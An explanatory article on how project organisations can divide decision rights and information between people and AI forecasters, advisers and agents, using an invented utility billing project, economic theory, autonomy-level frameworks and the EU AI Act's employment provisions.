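# Dividing decisions and information between people and AI in project teams

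## Decision rights in projects and what AI changes

A project is a temporary organisation that a company or public body sets up to deliver something specific, such as a hospital wing or a payroll system, and closes after delivery. The people in it constantly make choices that spend money or change what they will deliver, and someone needs the authority to make each one. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision and commit the organisation to it. Economists use the term in nearly the same sense. In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) define it as the power to decide on an action and take it, where "power" means that the decision will take effect.

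For most of the history of project management, people held all of these rights and produced most of the information they used to exercise them. AI systems now forecast a project's cost, write its reports and, in a few firms, carry out tasks on their own. An organisation that uses them has to settle which decisions the software may make, which stay with people, and what information each receives before deciding.

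The example from here on is an invented project. A utility is replacing its billing system over 14 months at a cost of £12 million. The project has a sponsor, a five-person board, a project manager and 30 staff. One AI system forecasts cost and delay and drafts the reports. A second system, an agent, can assign tasks to staff and place purchase orders with suppliers. The project generates about 60 change requests (proposals to alter something already agreed) and 40 purchase orders a month. That is roughly 100 decisions a month and 1,400 over the life of the project, not counting the many that nobody records. If the board made all 100 itself in one two-hour meeting a month, it would have about 72 seconds for each.

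### How a project spreads its decision rights

No board works like that, and project governance exists largely so that boards don't have to. It consists of the roles, meetings and rules by which an organisation directs a project and holds its managers to account. British central government has written down its version in some detail, and private firms commonly have the same parts under other names.

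The sponsor is the senior person who answers to the organisation for the project's cost and benefits. In *Governance and management*, a chapter of the UK Government's project handbook, the sponsor's title is senior responsible owner. This person owns the business case, the document that justifies the spending, and is the primary risk taker. A board and a project manager support the owner, but one named individual remains accountable. The project manager runs the daily work and drafts the governance framework, which includes authority limits, decision-making roles and degrees of autonomy. In a British department, then, the project manager would normally write down what an AI system may decide, and the sponsor would be accountable for ensuring that the arrangement is sound.

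The line between governing and managing is blurry, as the UK Government concedes, because boards delegate decisions to managers and managers refer matters back to boards. Four devices help keep this delegation and referral orderly.

The first is the stage gate, a planned point at which a board decides whether the project continues, changes or stops. The billing project might have one just before the team moves customer records to the new system. In Britain, independent reviewers examine large government projects at such points but do not make the decision. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Gate 2 Review* describes their output as guidance to the senior responsible owner and the project team. The UK Government's *Project Delivery Functional Standard* (2018; version 2.1, September 2025) lists starting a new stage as a formal decision, along with approving business cases, plans and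 baselines, setting tolerance, selecting suppliers and solutions, and pausing or ending the work. The standard allows conditional or phased decisions, so a board can let a stage begin on condition that someone fixes a known fault by a set date.

Tolerance is the deviation in cost, time or scope that a manager may accept without asking the level above. Suppose one stage of the billing project has a budget of £2 million and a cost tolerance of 5 per cent. The project manager may spend up to £2.1 million. If the forecast reaches £2.15 million, the manager has to escalate, that is, pass the decision to a person or body with more authority. Because escalation depends on a forecast, whoever produces the forecast has some influence over whether the board hears of the problem.

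Change control applies the same idea to requests to change the agreed plan. One person proposes a change, another works out how it would affect cost and time, and the request then goes to whoever has the authority to decide on a change of that size.

The last device is the RACI chart, a grid with tasks down the side and roles along the top. R marks the people responsible for doing the work, and A marks the person accountable for it, who signs it off. Many practitioners insist on a single A for each task. C marks people the team consults in a two-way exchange, and I marks people it only informs. For a purchase order in the billing project, the R might go to the engineer who needs the goods, the A to the project manager, the C to a finance specialist and the I to the sponsor. The chart is useful, but it doesn't show the amount above which the A moves to someone else, or the information the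 accountable person should have before signing. If the agent takes the engineer's place in that row, the chart looks almost the same, even though the work being signed off is now done very differently.

### Why authority belongs near the knowledge

The best-known economic argument for delegating starts from the limit on how much people can absorb. Jensen and Meckling therefore sort knowledge by how hard it is to transfer. General knowledge, such as prices and quantities, is easy to transfer, while specific knowledge, such as the quirks of one machine, the skills of one person, or scientific expertise, is hard. They count knowledge as transferred only if the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so forwarding a file is not enough.

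Decisions go better when the person with the right to make them also has the relevant knowledge. An organisation can arrange this by transferring either the knowledge or the decision right. Transferring the right is often cheaper when the knowledge is specific. However, the person who receives the right has their own aims, so the organisation has to pay for supervision and incentives. It still loses something, because no scheme of supervision aligns everybody's aims completely.

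Jensen and Meckling draw this as two cost curves that depend on *d*, the number of levels between the chief executive and the person who holds the right. I(*d*) is the cost of deciding on poor information, and A(*d*) is the cost of inconsistent aims. As the right moves down, I falls until the right reaches the level where the knowledge is, while A climbs from zero at an increasing rate. The organisation does best where the total, I(*d*) + A(*d*), is lowest. At that point, the next step down would reduce I by as much as it would raise A, or −I′(*d*) = A′(*d*). Since A is still rising at the level where I is lowest, the right should stop somewhat above the best-informed person. Even then, poor information and inconsistent aims will each cause some bad decisions.

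People at every level of a project have specific knowledge. In the billing project, a tester may be the only person who understands why an old tariff table keeps failing, while the sponsor knows how the company's directors would react to a late launch. No one can tell in advance which details will matter, so to be sure of passing on the crucial fact, the tester would have to pass on a great many facts, and the sponsor would never use most of them.

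AI affects that cost, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Long before current AI systems, Jensen and Meckling judged the effect of information technology on delegation to be ambiguous and gave an example of each direction. The bakery chain Mrs. Fields' Cookies used computers to send detailed sales data to headquarters, which then directed its shops almost hour by hour. The department store J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its local managers, who took over much of the buying previously done in New York. A system that condenses 60 change requests into two pages could likewise move decisions up to the board. If the team had the same system, it could give them the wider view that people once needed seniority to get, which would support moving decisions down.

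The theory only partly fits an AI agent treated as one more delegate. It fits reasonably well on knowledge, since the agent in the billing project has the order history and the price lists but not what a supplier told the project manager by phone. It fits less well on incentives, because Jensen and Meckling had in mind self-interested employees who respond to pay and evaluation. Software has no career to protect, but its working objective can still diverge from the company's. An agent configured to prevent idle time may order early and pay too much. A bonus scheme will not correct this, but spending limits and checks might.

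Their paper also makes a distinction that suits AI rather well. Following earlier work by Fama and Jensen, they separate the rights to initiate and implement a proposal from the rights to ratify it and monitor the results. A decision in a large organisation is usually a chain of these steps. The billing agent could therefore propose an order and place it once a person has ratified it, without holding the whole decision right.

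### Formal and real authority

Splitting a decision in this way keeps a person formally in charge, but that person may not control the decision in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but will refrain if the subordinate is much better informed and their aims are close enough, because an uninformed superior who interferes may well choose something worse. The superior then approves whatever the subordinate proposes, and the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

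Overload and urgency make this more likely. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who are not involved until they receive the finished annual report, when they can usually do little except approve it.

A status report drafted by an AI system can put a project board in much the same position. Suppose that in month eight the billing project's forecasting system estimates that the transfer of customer records will finish five weeks late. Its draft report offers the board two options, hiring contractors or postponing the launch. It omits a third, launching with business customers first, which a developer had suggested in the change log. The busy project manager corrects two figures and sends the report on. The board talks for twenty minutes and hires the contractors. It still had its full formal authority and could have asked for other options, but the report had limited the choice to two,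 and no board member knew of the third.

People who write project reports had this kind of influence before AI. In an article from APM, Britain's Association for Project Management, the technology executive Rob Windle says that project managers influence "what is measured, how it is interpreted, and what reaches decision-makers". Managers who use AI to draft their reports give up part of this influence, and whether they keep the rest depends on how closely they read the draft.

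### Forecaster, adviser, agent

How much real authority an AI system acquires depends partly on its job. A forecaster estimates a quantity, such as the final cost or the completion date. An adviser in the fuller sense also selects and words information when it summarises documents, drafts reports or recommends an option. Both count as AI advisers because neither acts, so a person still has to do something before money is spent. An AI agent acts, for instance by assigning a task or placing an order.

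Advice of both sorts is now common in project work. According to APM, 36% of project professionals worked in organisations that used AI in projects in 2023, and 70% did by the autumn of 2025. In APM's survey of 1,000 British project professionals, published in April 2026, 27% described AI as fully embedded in their workflows. Forecasting uses included predicting project outcomes (25%) and forecasting risk (22%). Advisory uses included decision support (24%), administrative help such as summarising documents (23%), reports and dashboards (22%), and help with allocating resources (21%) and scheduling tasks (18%). It is unclear from APM's summary whether these percentages refer to everyone surveyed or only to the 27%, so the order of the uses is more reliable than their size. The US-based Project Management Institute (PMI) recommends AI for drafting plans, status reports and messages to stakeholders.

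Agents are much rarer. *State of AI in Construction Project Management 2026* (Cerexhe, 2026) reports a survey of 108 construction project professionals, conducted between March and June of that year. Only 9.3% (ten people) used AI agents, while 46.3% planned to, 21.3% knew what agents were but would not hand tasks over to them, and 23.1% did not know what an agent was. The sample is small, and Cerexhe co-founded Mastt, which sells AI software to this market, so the figure for planned use is more suspect than the low figure for current use. Another vendor's report, Smartsheet's *2026 Project and Portfolio Management Priorities Report*, describes agents as digital full-time employees that handle routine execution, but this is a sales vision and is little evidence of what agents do in projects today.

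A less noticed finding in Cerexhe's survey may matter more for decision rights. Two thirds of respondents had used ChatGPT for work in the previous three months and half had used Microsoft Copilot, but only 3.7% had used the AI features inside Procore, Autodesk or similar construction software. Reporting was the area where most of them, 84.3%, thought AI could add value. Much of the AI advice in projects therefore probably comes from people consulting general-purpose assistants, which RACI charts are unlikely to show.

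People can divide a decision with the same type of AI system in different ways. *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go* (Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade, 2024) outlines several. People may set the direction while AI handles the details, as when the billing project's manager ranks the work and the agent assigns it. AI may decide independently while people oversee and review, as when the agent places orders and the manager reviews them on Fridays. Or people and AI may each work on part of the problem and combine their results into a final answer. The paper presents these as future possibilities and does not measure which works better.

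### From decision-maker to steward

*From Traditional to AI-Augmented Project Management* (Kocet and Vrečko, 2026), a paper from the University of Maribor in Slovenia, describes how AI changes the project manager's job. In their account, the manager used to be the primary decision-maker and is becoming a "sense maker, orchestrator, and steward of AI-supported decisions". Forecasts once made before the work began now change continually, and live data supplement periodic reviews. The manager spends less effort producing knowledge and more interpreting, checking and questioning the system's output. People remain formally accountable, but algorithms help shape the inputs to decisions, the perception of risk and the evaluation of performance. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, some real authority moves even though formal authority stays where it was.

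Kocet and Vrečko built their framework from existing literature and acknowledge that it has not been tested empirically. They expect it to fit large, data-rich projects better than small or highly creative ones, and to work poorly in organisations with weak governance or little understanding of AI. The limited survey evidence suggests a slower change than the word "steward" implies. When Cerexhe asked construction project managers whether AI had altered their daily work over the past year, 9.3% said significantly, 43.5% said somewhat, and 45.4% reported little or no change. The question was about work in general, so the answers don't show whether authority had moved in the way Kocet and Vrečko describe.

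The billing project is this kind of project, and the change would be easy to see there. Its manager approves about 40 purchase orders a month, one at a time. If the agent placed them instead, the manager would spend the same hours setting rules for orders, checking unusual ones and explaining to the sponsor an order that no person chose.

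## List the project's decisions and sort them

Spending limits and approval rules for an AI agent must be set for particular decisions, but project plans and RACI charts list tasks. "Produce the monthly report" is one line in the billing project's plan, yet whoever does it chooses which risks the board reads about, which version of the schedule to measure delay against, and which option to put first. A team that asks only whether AI can do the task hands over these choices too, probably without noticing.

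### From tasks to decisions

A decision belongs on the list if two competent people could reasonably choose differently and the difference would matter to cost, time, scope or the people affected. The obvious ones will be in the change log, the purchase orders and the board's minutes. Others are harder to find because nobody thinks of them as decisions.

Suppose the billing project's risk register, the running list of things that might go wrong, has 70 entries in month six, and the board report has room for eight. A person or a piece of software chooses which 62 to leave out. The definition of an exception also affects what the board sees. The forecasting system flags any task likely to finish more than ten days late, a limit that may simply be the vendor's default setting. This gives six flags this month, while a five-day limit would have given the board fifteen to discuss.

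Decisions built into default settings are the easiest to miss. If the agent places an order whenever the approver has not replied within 48 hours, orders go through unreviewed while the approver is on holiday. The person who configured that rule made a decision about spending authority, even if it felt like routine setup. Making the list therefore includes reading each AI tool's settings and asking the people who write reports what they usually leave out.

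Two recent frameworks treat such choices as a matter of authority. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues reviewed how companies delegate to agents in supply chains in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), and found that delegation can begin with interpreting and prioritising information, well before an agent plans or buys anything. Zheng, Pan and Lan argued in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) that in research teams of scientists and AI, whoever selects the alternatives influences the decision. The drafted report influenced the billing project's board in the same way in month eight.

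The list should contain classes of decision, since nobody can plan for 1,400 individual ones. The right level of detail depends on the classes' purpose. Zheng and colleagues suggest enough detail to distinguish the consequential judgements, and warn that finer divisions bring other difficulties. For a project, a practical rule is to split a class when its parts should go to different people or need different information. By this rule, "purchase orders" would become at least two classes, because a repeat order from a known supplier needs little more than a price check, while a first order from a new supplier needs a check on the supplier too. The billing project would probably end up with a few dozen classes.

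### Splitting a decision into steps

Even a narrow class is usually too large a unit to give to one party. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the source of the distinction that Jensen and Meckling later used, divide the decision process into four steps:

- **Initiation**: generating proposals for the use of resources.
- **Ratification**: choosing which proposals to carry out.
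- **Implementation**: carrying out the ratified proposals.
- **Monitoring**: measuring how well the decision-makers performed, and rewarding them accordingly.

They call initiation and implementation together "decision management", because the same people usually do both. Ratification and monitoring make up "decision control". Their main claim is that when decision-makers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, an organisation survives partly because it separates management from control, so that no individual has exclusive rights to both over the same decision. Auditors apply the idea when they recommend that an employee who sends out bills should have no part in receiving or recording the payments.

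A project manager spends the organisation's money, and an AI agent has no money at stake, so the argument for separation seems to apply to both. An agent that places orders should not also confirm that the goods arrived. Still, Fama and Jensen wrote about people, and they drew their evidence from how existing corporations, partnerships, mutual funds and charities are organised, without comparing results under different arrangements. They also accept that separation costs something. A small firm can do without it if the owner has all the relevant information, because the owner pays for the mistakes. A project has no such owner, but some of its decisions involve so little money that a second signature would cost more than the errors it prevented.

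A good deal of work comes between a proposal and its ratification. A scheme from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, helps to divide it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine may take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions in the same system.

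An earlier ten-level scale, which Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea equipment, shows how wide the range is. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. At successively higher levels, it lists the options, narrows them to a few, suggests one, and carries out its suggestion if the person approves. Above that, it gives the person a limited time to veto, and higher still it acts first and tells the person afterwards. At the top, it decides everything and ignores the person. The ordering agent's 48-hour rule is a time-limited veto, one level above asking for approval, although the people it affects might well describe it as approval.

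Each scheme fills a gap in the other. Fama and Jensen say little about who gathers and analyses the information that ratification depends on, which is the work most AI in projects now does. The four functions end when the action is complete, so they omit the later check on whether the decision was good.

One change request shows how a team can divide a decision between people and AI. In month five the utility's business customers ask for a single invoice covering several sites, and the head of customer service initiates the decision by submitting a change request. The AI system searches the design documents for the parts of the billing system that would have to change, and estimates a cost of £18,000 and a delay of six days. Both functions are close to fully automatic, though a developer looks over the estimate. The team keeps automation low for the selection. The AI lists three ways to meet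 the request and the option of refusing it, but recommends none of them. The project manager, who may approve changes of up to £25,000, picks one. The agent assigns the work and orders a software licence within the approved sum. Two months later a finance specialist compares the actual cost with the estimate, because the AI system, though it could do this in seconds, would be checking its own forecast.

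In this arrangement the AI does most of the work but has no part in ratification or monitoring. If it simply marked one of the options "recommended", though, a manager with 60 requests a month might accept the recommendation nearly every time, giving the AI real authority over a step the team had meant to keep.

Zheng and colleagues treat proposing, approving, redirecting, stopping and escalating as separate actions, each needing its own authorisation. They note that an AI "critic" may find a fault without having any authority to stop the work. A project can therefore authorise AI to take an action but not to reverse it. For example, the billing project could let the AI system pause the transfer of customer records when it detects damaged ones, but allow only a person to restart the transfer. A mistaken pause would delay the transfer by a few hours, while a mistaken restart could damage the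 remaining records.

### What role is left for the person

The steps describe what the AI does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes the same division from the user's side, using five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The ordering agent could run at any of the five levels.

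As an **operator**, the manager plans the ordering and asks the agent for help, perhaps to compare prices or fill in a form. As a **collaborator**, the manager prepares some of the month's orders and the agent prepares the rest, though the manager can edit or take over the agent's orders at any time. As a **consultant**, the manager can no longer do this. The agent plans and prepares the orders and asks about preferences, such as whether speed matters more than price this month, and the manager replies with comments and requests. An **approver** hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a password or signature to proceed. An **observer** can read the log and switch the agent off, but cannot influence it in any other way.

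The distinction between consultant and approver is the one most relevant to hidden decisions. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with an agent writing a research report. If the user is a consultant, the agent may ask what the report's format should achieve, so the user helps to shape the choice. If the user is an approver, the agent picks a format itself and then asks the user to confirm it.

Feng and colleagues suggest the operator level for high-stakes work that demands much expertise, and the approver level for work with many minor decisions. They doubt that the observer level is worth its risks in most cases, except perhaps in closed test environments and in tasks where human intervention demonstrably makes the result worse. They also point out that an agent at the approver level, told to seek approval for consequential actions, may not be able to tell reliably which actions are consequential.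 A list of decision classes partly solves this problem, because people can decide beforehand which classes are consequential and the agent only has to match an order to a class, though it can still choose the wrong one.

They mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A team can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a simple one run unattended on a narrow job. The same agent can therefore have different levels of autonomy for different decisions. The billing project's manager could be an observer for repeat orders under £2,000 and an approver for everything larger.

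*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scale to classify a company's in-house agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. This shows interest in the scale but is not evidence of safety. Trumpler and colleagues object that such classifications are coarse and leave room for personal judgement, and propose a continuous score instead. They tried it in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy was only weakly related to cost, and more autonomous agents helped the companies nearer the source of supply but harmed those nearer the customer. A simulated supply chain is very different from a project, so the result is not a basis for advice on ordering. It gives some support to treating autonomy and capability as separate, and is a reason to doubt that one level would suit every decision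 in an organisation.

### The AI Decision Matrix

None of these schemes gives a full method for choosing who should do what. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026) attempts to provide one. It comes from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), which its member companies fund. The paper's AI Decision Matrix sorts business decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity depends on how clearly the data determine the answer. It is low if the decision is repeatable and predictable, and high if several interpretations are reasonable. Risk is low if a wrong decision would have little impact and people could reverse it, and high if it would do significant financial, operational or reputational damage, which is often harder to reverse.

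The two dimensions produce four types of decision. For each, MIT CISR divides the work into framing (defining the problem, constraints and criteria for success), acting (everything from gathering information to carrying out approved steps) and learning (following the results, answering for them and updating the system).

| Type and advice | Ambiguity / risk | Who frames | Who acts | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
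| Routine: automate | Low / low | People, who write the rules in advance | AI | AI, while a human process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential: manage | Low / high | People, who set the risk tolerance, trade-offs and guardrails | AI, while people monitor it and handle exceptions | A human risk owner with authority to change the AI |
| Exploratory: enable | High / low | People and AI together, revising as they go | AI, while people monitor it | The individuals or teams using the AI |
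| Strategic: lead | High / high | Executive sponsors | People, with AI in support | Executive sponsors |

One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company, had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026. Some of their work is routine and some is consequential. In the routine example, an agent turns a marketer's request into a database query and produces a list of customers for a campaign, which cut the time for that job by 60 per cent. The consequential example is customer service, where agents resolve more than 60 per cent of the questions customers ask in the company's app. One NZ's leaders ruled that the company must never give a customer a wrong price, and they used that rule to decide which customer interactions needed a person. They also introduced agents to small groups of customers first.

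Marketing ideas and content count as exploratory because staff can correct a poor draft before it does any harm. MIT CISR's example of a strategic decision is how to balance demand and capacity in the phone network. Fifteen agents analyse network data, others coordinate them, and people weigh reliability and customer experience against cost. Whatever the type of decision, One NZ requires each agent to have a named business owner who answers for its results before it is deployed. The chief financial officer was the owner of an agent that reconciles financial records.

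MIT CISR based the matrix on about 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. Most of the interviewees it describes were chief information officers, heads of AI or data, and others who run such programmes. They are well placed to describe how their companies divide decisions, but less likely to volunteer that the division has worked badly. One NZ approved the company material that MIT CISR used. The work doesn't compare outcomes at companies that followed the matrix with outcomes at companies that divided decisions some other way. The two 60 per cent figures measure speed and volume, so they don't show whether the campaigns reached better customers or the app gave correct answers.

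The cases also fit the four types less neatly than the labels suggest. In the routine case, marketing teams still review each audience before they launch a campaign. In the consequential case, agents already settle most questions. The teams that used AI for exploratory content are now developing campaigns that agents would run from start to finish, which MIT CISR itself regards as a move into strategic work. In its network, One NZ has been adding more "closed-loop" automation, in which systems act on their own analysis. Volume, customers' patience and the company's growing confidence seem to affect the division of decisions as much as ambiguity and risk do.

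Learning from results is also harder in a project. One NZ makes the same kinds of decision every day and can improve its agents as results arrive. The billing project will place several hundred purchase orders, which is enough to learn from, but it will go live only once. When it closes, the people the matrix would put in charge of learning will move to other jobs.

### Why one score for risk is too few

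The most serious weakness for someone designing a division is that "risk" combines the size of a loss with how easily the decision can be undone. Decisions that could lose the same amount often differ in how easily they can be undone. Suppose the agent assigns five testers, who each cost £400 a day, to the wrong part of the system. The mistake costs £2,000 if the team leader notices the next morning, and £30,000 if it continues for three weeks (15 working days). If the agent instead places a non-refundable order for £30,000 of equipment that the project does not need, the whole sum is lost at once.

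Both mistakes can cost £30,000 and might get the same risk score, but they need different controls. A daily look at the testers' assignments is enough, while a check on the equipment order would help only before the order goes out.

The example also shows that whether a decision can be reversed depends on when someone notices a problem. A supplier may accept returns for 14 days, but if the team doesn't open the box until week six, it can no longer reverse the order.

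Small decisions that repeat can also add up to large losses. Suppose 30 of the 40 monthly orders are repeat orders averaging £1,500, and a badly written rule leads the agent to pay 8 per cent too much on each. One such error costs £120, which a manager could reasonably call low risk. Over 14 months the agent places 420 of these orders, worth £630,000, and overpays by £50,400. Thirty engineers buying for themselves would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out, whereas the agent would repeat the same one. Any loss score should therefore cover the whole class of decisions as well as each single decision, and limits on cumulative spending are also needed.

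"Acting" is also too broad a category. MIT CISR's definition includes gathering information, generating options, recommending or authorising an action, and executing it. A project manager most needs to settle whether AI may authorise anything in a consequential decision, and saying that AI "acts" leaves this open. The steps from Fama and Jensen and the functions from Parasuraman and colleagues should replace "acting".

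Two recent documents list the relevant properties separately. In January 2026, IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media authority, published a governance framework for agentic AI that treats the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy as separate risk factors. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes a task's criticality, uncertainty, verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility. Automated checks may be enough for easily verified work such as a mathematical proof, but work that is hard to verify, such as open-ended research, requires a highly trusted delegate or expensive supervision. Neither document shows that separating the factors leads to better decisions. The argument for separating them is that each affects a different part of the design.

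A project can score each decision on four factors. **Loss** is the damage from one wrong decision and from a year of similar ones, and it indicates how senior the person who ratifies the decision should be. **Reversibility** determines whether a person must check before the action or may check afterwards. **Ambiguity** affects who should frame the question and draw up the options. **How soon the outcome is known** affects whether anyone will discover an error in time to undo it, and whether the project can gather enough results before it closes to justify giving the AI more freedom.

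The billing project might define a low loss as under £5,000 and a high loss as over £100,000 or any significant harm to customers. Ambiguity would be low if two specialists with the same data would almost always agree. It helps to have two people score each class independently, because disagreement between them is a sign of ambiguity. The team should not add the four scores together, because a total would rate a large, reversible mistake the same as a small, permanent one, repeating the matrix's fault.

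### Ten decisions from the billing project

The table gives the scores for ten types of decision. The last column is a first proposal, subject to any law that requires people to make a decision and to tests of whether people or AI decide better.

| Decision | Loss if wrong | Can people undo it? | Ambiguity | When the outcome shows | First proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign a routine task | Low | Easily | Low | Days | Agent assigns; team leader checks daily and can reassign |
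| Place a repeat order under £2,000 | Low singly, medium in total | Partly | Low | Weeks | Agent orders; finance specialist monitors prices and totals |
| Place a £40,000 order with a new supplier | Medium | Hardly | Medium | Months | Agent proposes; manager ratifies; agent orders |
| Classify a change request as minor or major | Medium | Easily, until work starts | Medium | Weeks | Manager writes the rule; AI applies it; manager samples the "minor" ones |
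| Approve a minor change | Medium | Partly | Medium | Weeks | AI estimates the effects; manager ratifies; agent implements |
| Escalate a forecast breach of tolerance | High if missed, low if false | Easily if false | Low | Weeks | AI alerts the manager and the board together |
| Select risks for the board report | High | Partly | High | Months, or never | AI drafts; manager selects; a second person samples the omissions |
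| Choose the default option in a board paper | High | Partly | High | Months | AI suggests options; manager frames them; board chooses |
| Fix a rule for converting an old tariff | Low before launch, high after | Easily before launch, hardly after | Medium | First bills, unless tests reveal it | AI drafts and tests; billing specialist ratifies |
| Go live | High | Hardly | High | Weeks to months | AI supplies forecasts; board ratifies; sponsor answers for it |

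Escalation is the row where AI gets more authority than the stakes might suggest. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the board's time, while a missed problem could delay the project by months. It is therefore safe to let AI raise alarms but not suppress them. Two other rows are much harder to sort.

Choosing risks for the board report is less routine than it looks. Software can sort the register's 70 entries by their scores for likelihood and impact and take the top eight, but those scores are themselves judgements, often made in a hurry by people who had never met the problem before. In the terms of the matrix, the data do not fully determine the answer, and next month's report cannot always correct an error. Suppose the ninth risk, just below the cut, is that the only tester who understands the old tariff table may leave. In month six the board could have paid for a second person to learn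 the table. By month nine the tester has gone, and including the risk in the report will not bring back the knowledge.

The outcome of leaving a risk out of a report is also unusually hard to learn from. If the risk never materialises, nobody will know whether the omission was sensible or lucky, and if it does, few people will trace the damage to a report from three months before. An AI system could therefore select risks badly for the whole project and still appear reliable, so the proposal leaves the selection to the manager and has a second person read some of the omitted entries.

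The tariff rule is hard to sort because its scores change during the project. Old tariffs contain oddities, such as a discount that a predecessor company promised in the 1990s, and someone has to decide how the new system will calculate each one. Suppose a rule overcharges 60,000 customers by £1.20 a month. If a test reveals the error in month ten, a developer can correct it in an afternoon. But if the system launches with the error and nobody notices for three months, the utility owes £216,000 in refunds, must write to 60,000 households and may have to explain itself to a regulator.

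Before launch, the AI system can draft rules and run them against old bills with little supervision, since the team can easily correct any error the tests catch. But the specialist who approves a rule in month ten is approving every bill it will later produce, so that approval should get the score that applies after launch. From launch day, the same specialist should also approve any change to a rule before it takes effect, including corrections the AI system could have made on its own a week earlier.

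## Find the decisions that law and professional standards keep with people

Neither British nor European Union law has a general rule that a person must schedule a project, approve a purchase order or forecast a cost. The law on contracts, safety and procurement still applies, and the utility is responsible for an unlawful order whether an engineer or an AI agent placed it. But the utility can choose how to divide most of the billing project's decisions between people and AI.

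Decisions about individual workers are different, and they can include more than task assignment. If the new supplier for a £40,000 order is a self-employed developer, an AI system that shortlists suppliers is selecting a person for work. If the AI predicts which staff are likely to resign, to inform the risk register, it is assessing their behaviour. The project's list of decisions therefore needs another column showing whether each decision affects an identifiable person and whether the AI uses data about one.

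Which laws apply also depends on where those people work. Suppose the utility is British and employs 20 of the project's staff in Britain and ten testers in Ireland. British data protection law covers the staff in Britain, while the EU's data protection law and AI Act cover the testers. The AI Act also applies to organisations outside the EU when people in the EU use their systems' output.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

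The AI Act attaches its heaviest duties, short of outright bans, to "high-risk" systems. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists some of these systems, and point 4 covers those used in employment. Part (a) covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people. Part (b) covers AI intended to make decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of a working relationship, to monitor and assess people's performance and behaviour at work, or to assign tasks based on their "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Such systems can appreciably affect workers' careers, livelihoods and rights, according to the EU AI Act's *Recital 57*.

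Whether an agent that assigns tasks is high-risk therefore depends heavily on the data it uses to assign them. The European Commission's published examples of high-risk systems include a law firm's system that allocates client work using a score built from lawyers' billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to emails. They also include a scheduler that uses punctuality and managers' ratings to give the best performers the most important shifts. The Commission does not classify a desk-booking tool as high-risk, nor a system that tracks parcels and alerts the employee in charge when one strays from its route.

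None of the Commission's examples assigns tasks by skill and availability alone. The closest is a public administration that allocates teachers or doctors to posts by test scores, seniority, preferences and vacancies. The Commission considers this high-risk because the allocation determines working conditions and career paths. Test scores measure something close to skill, so a project can't assume that a skills-based agent is outside the high-risk category merely because it ignores past performance. The billing agent assigns testing tasks that last days, whereas a posting may last years. This difference supports treating the agent as outside the category, but it isn't conclusive.

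Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work and don't materially influence a decision. The Commission's examples include software that compiles attendance records into monthly reports, and a writing assistant that improves the wording of a promotion report after the manager has finished evaluating the employee. The exemption isn't available if the system profiles people, and the EU's definition of profiling includes automated analysis or prediction of someone's work performance. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) highlights this in its account of the Commission's draft guidelines, and reports that a recruitment tool that meaningfully shapes access to roles stays high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

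A project might cross the line without noticing when it forecasts completion dates. Suppose the billing project's forecasting system learns that one tester's tasks usually finish three days late, and adds three days to every task she receives. The board sees only a completion date, but the system has evaluated a worker's performance to produce it. The utility could argue that the evaluation was incidental to forecasting, as monitoring was in the parcel example. It could avoid needing that argument by having the system learn the average duration of each type of task, without using names.

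### What the AI Act requires of vendor and employer

A high-risk label does not reserve the decision for a person. Article 14 concerns the design of the system. The provider, usually the company that develops it, must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
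- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

Article 14 would allow the billing agent to assign tasks by past performance without anyone approving each assignment, as long as someone could follow what the agent was doing and overrule it.

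Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from an Austrian regulator, explains that under the two articles the provider supplies the tools for oversight, and the deployer assigns people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and supports them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must also follow the instructions for use, manage the input data, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, report risks and incidents, and inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya requires an employer to tell the affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the system. In the billing project, the leader of the test team would need training on the agent and permission to overrule it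 without first asking the sponsor.

Under Article 25, an employer also takes on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of an existing system in a way that makes it high-risk. The utility might do this by connecting a skills-based agent to records of each tester's mistakes. A manager might do it by pasting three months of timesheets into ChatGPT and asking who should join the launch team. The second case is harder to spot because nobody would have recorded ChatGPT as a system for managing staff. A rule against putting individual performance data into general-purpose assistants would prevent it.

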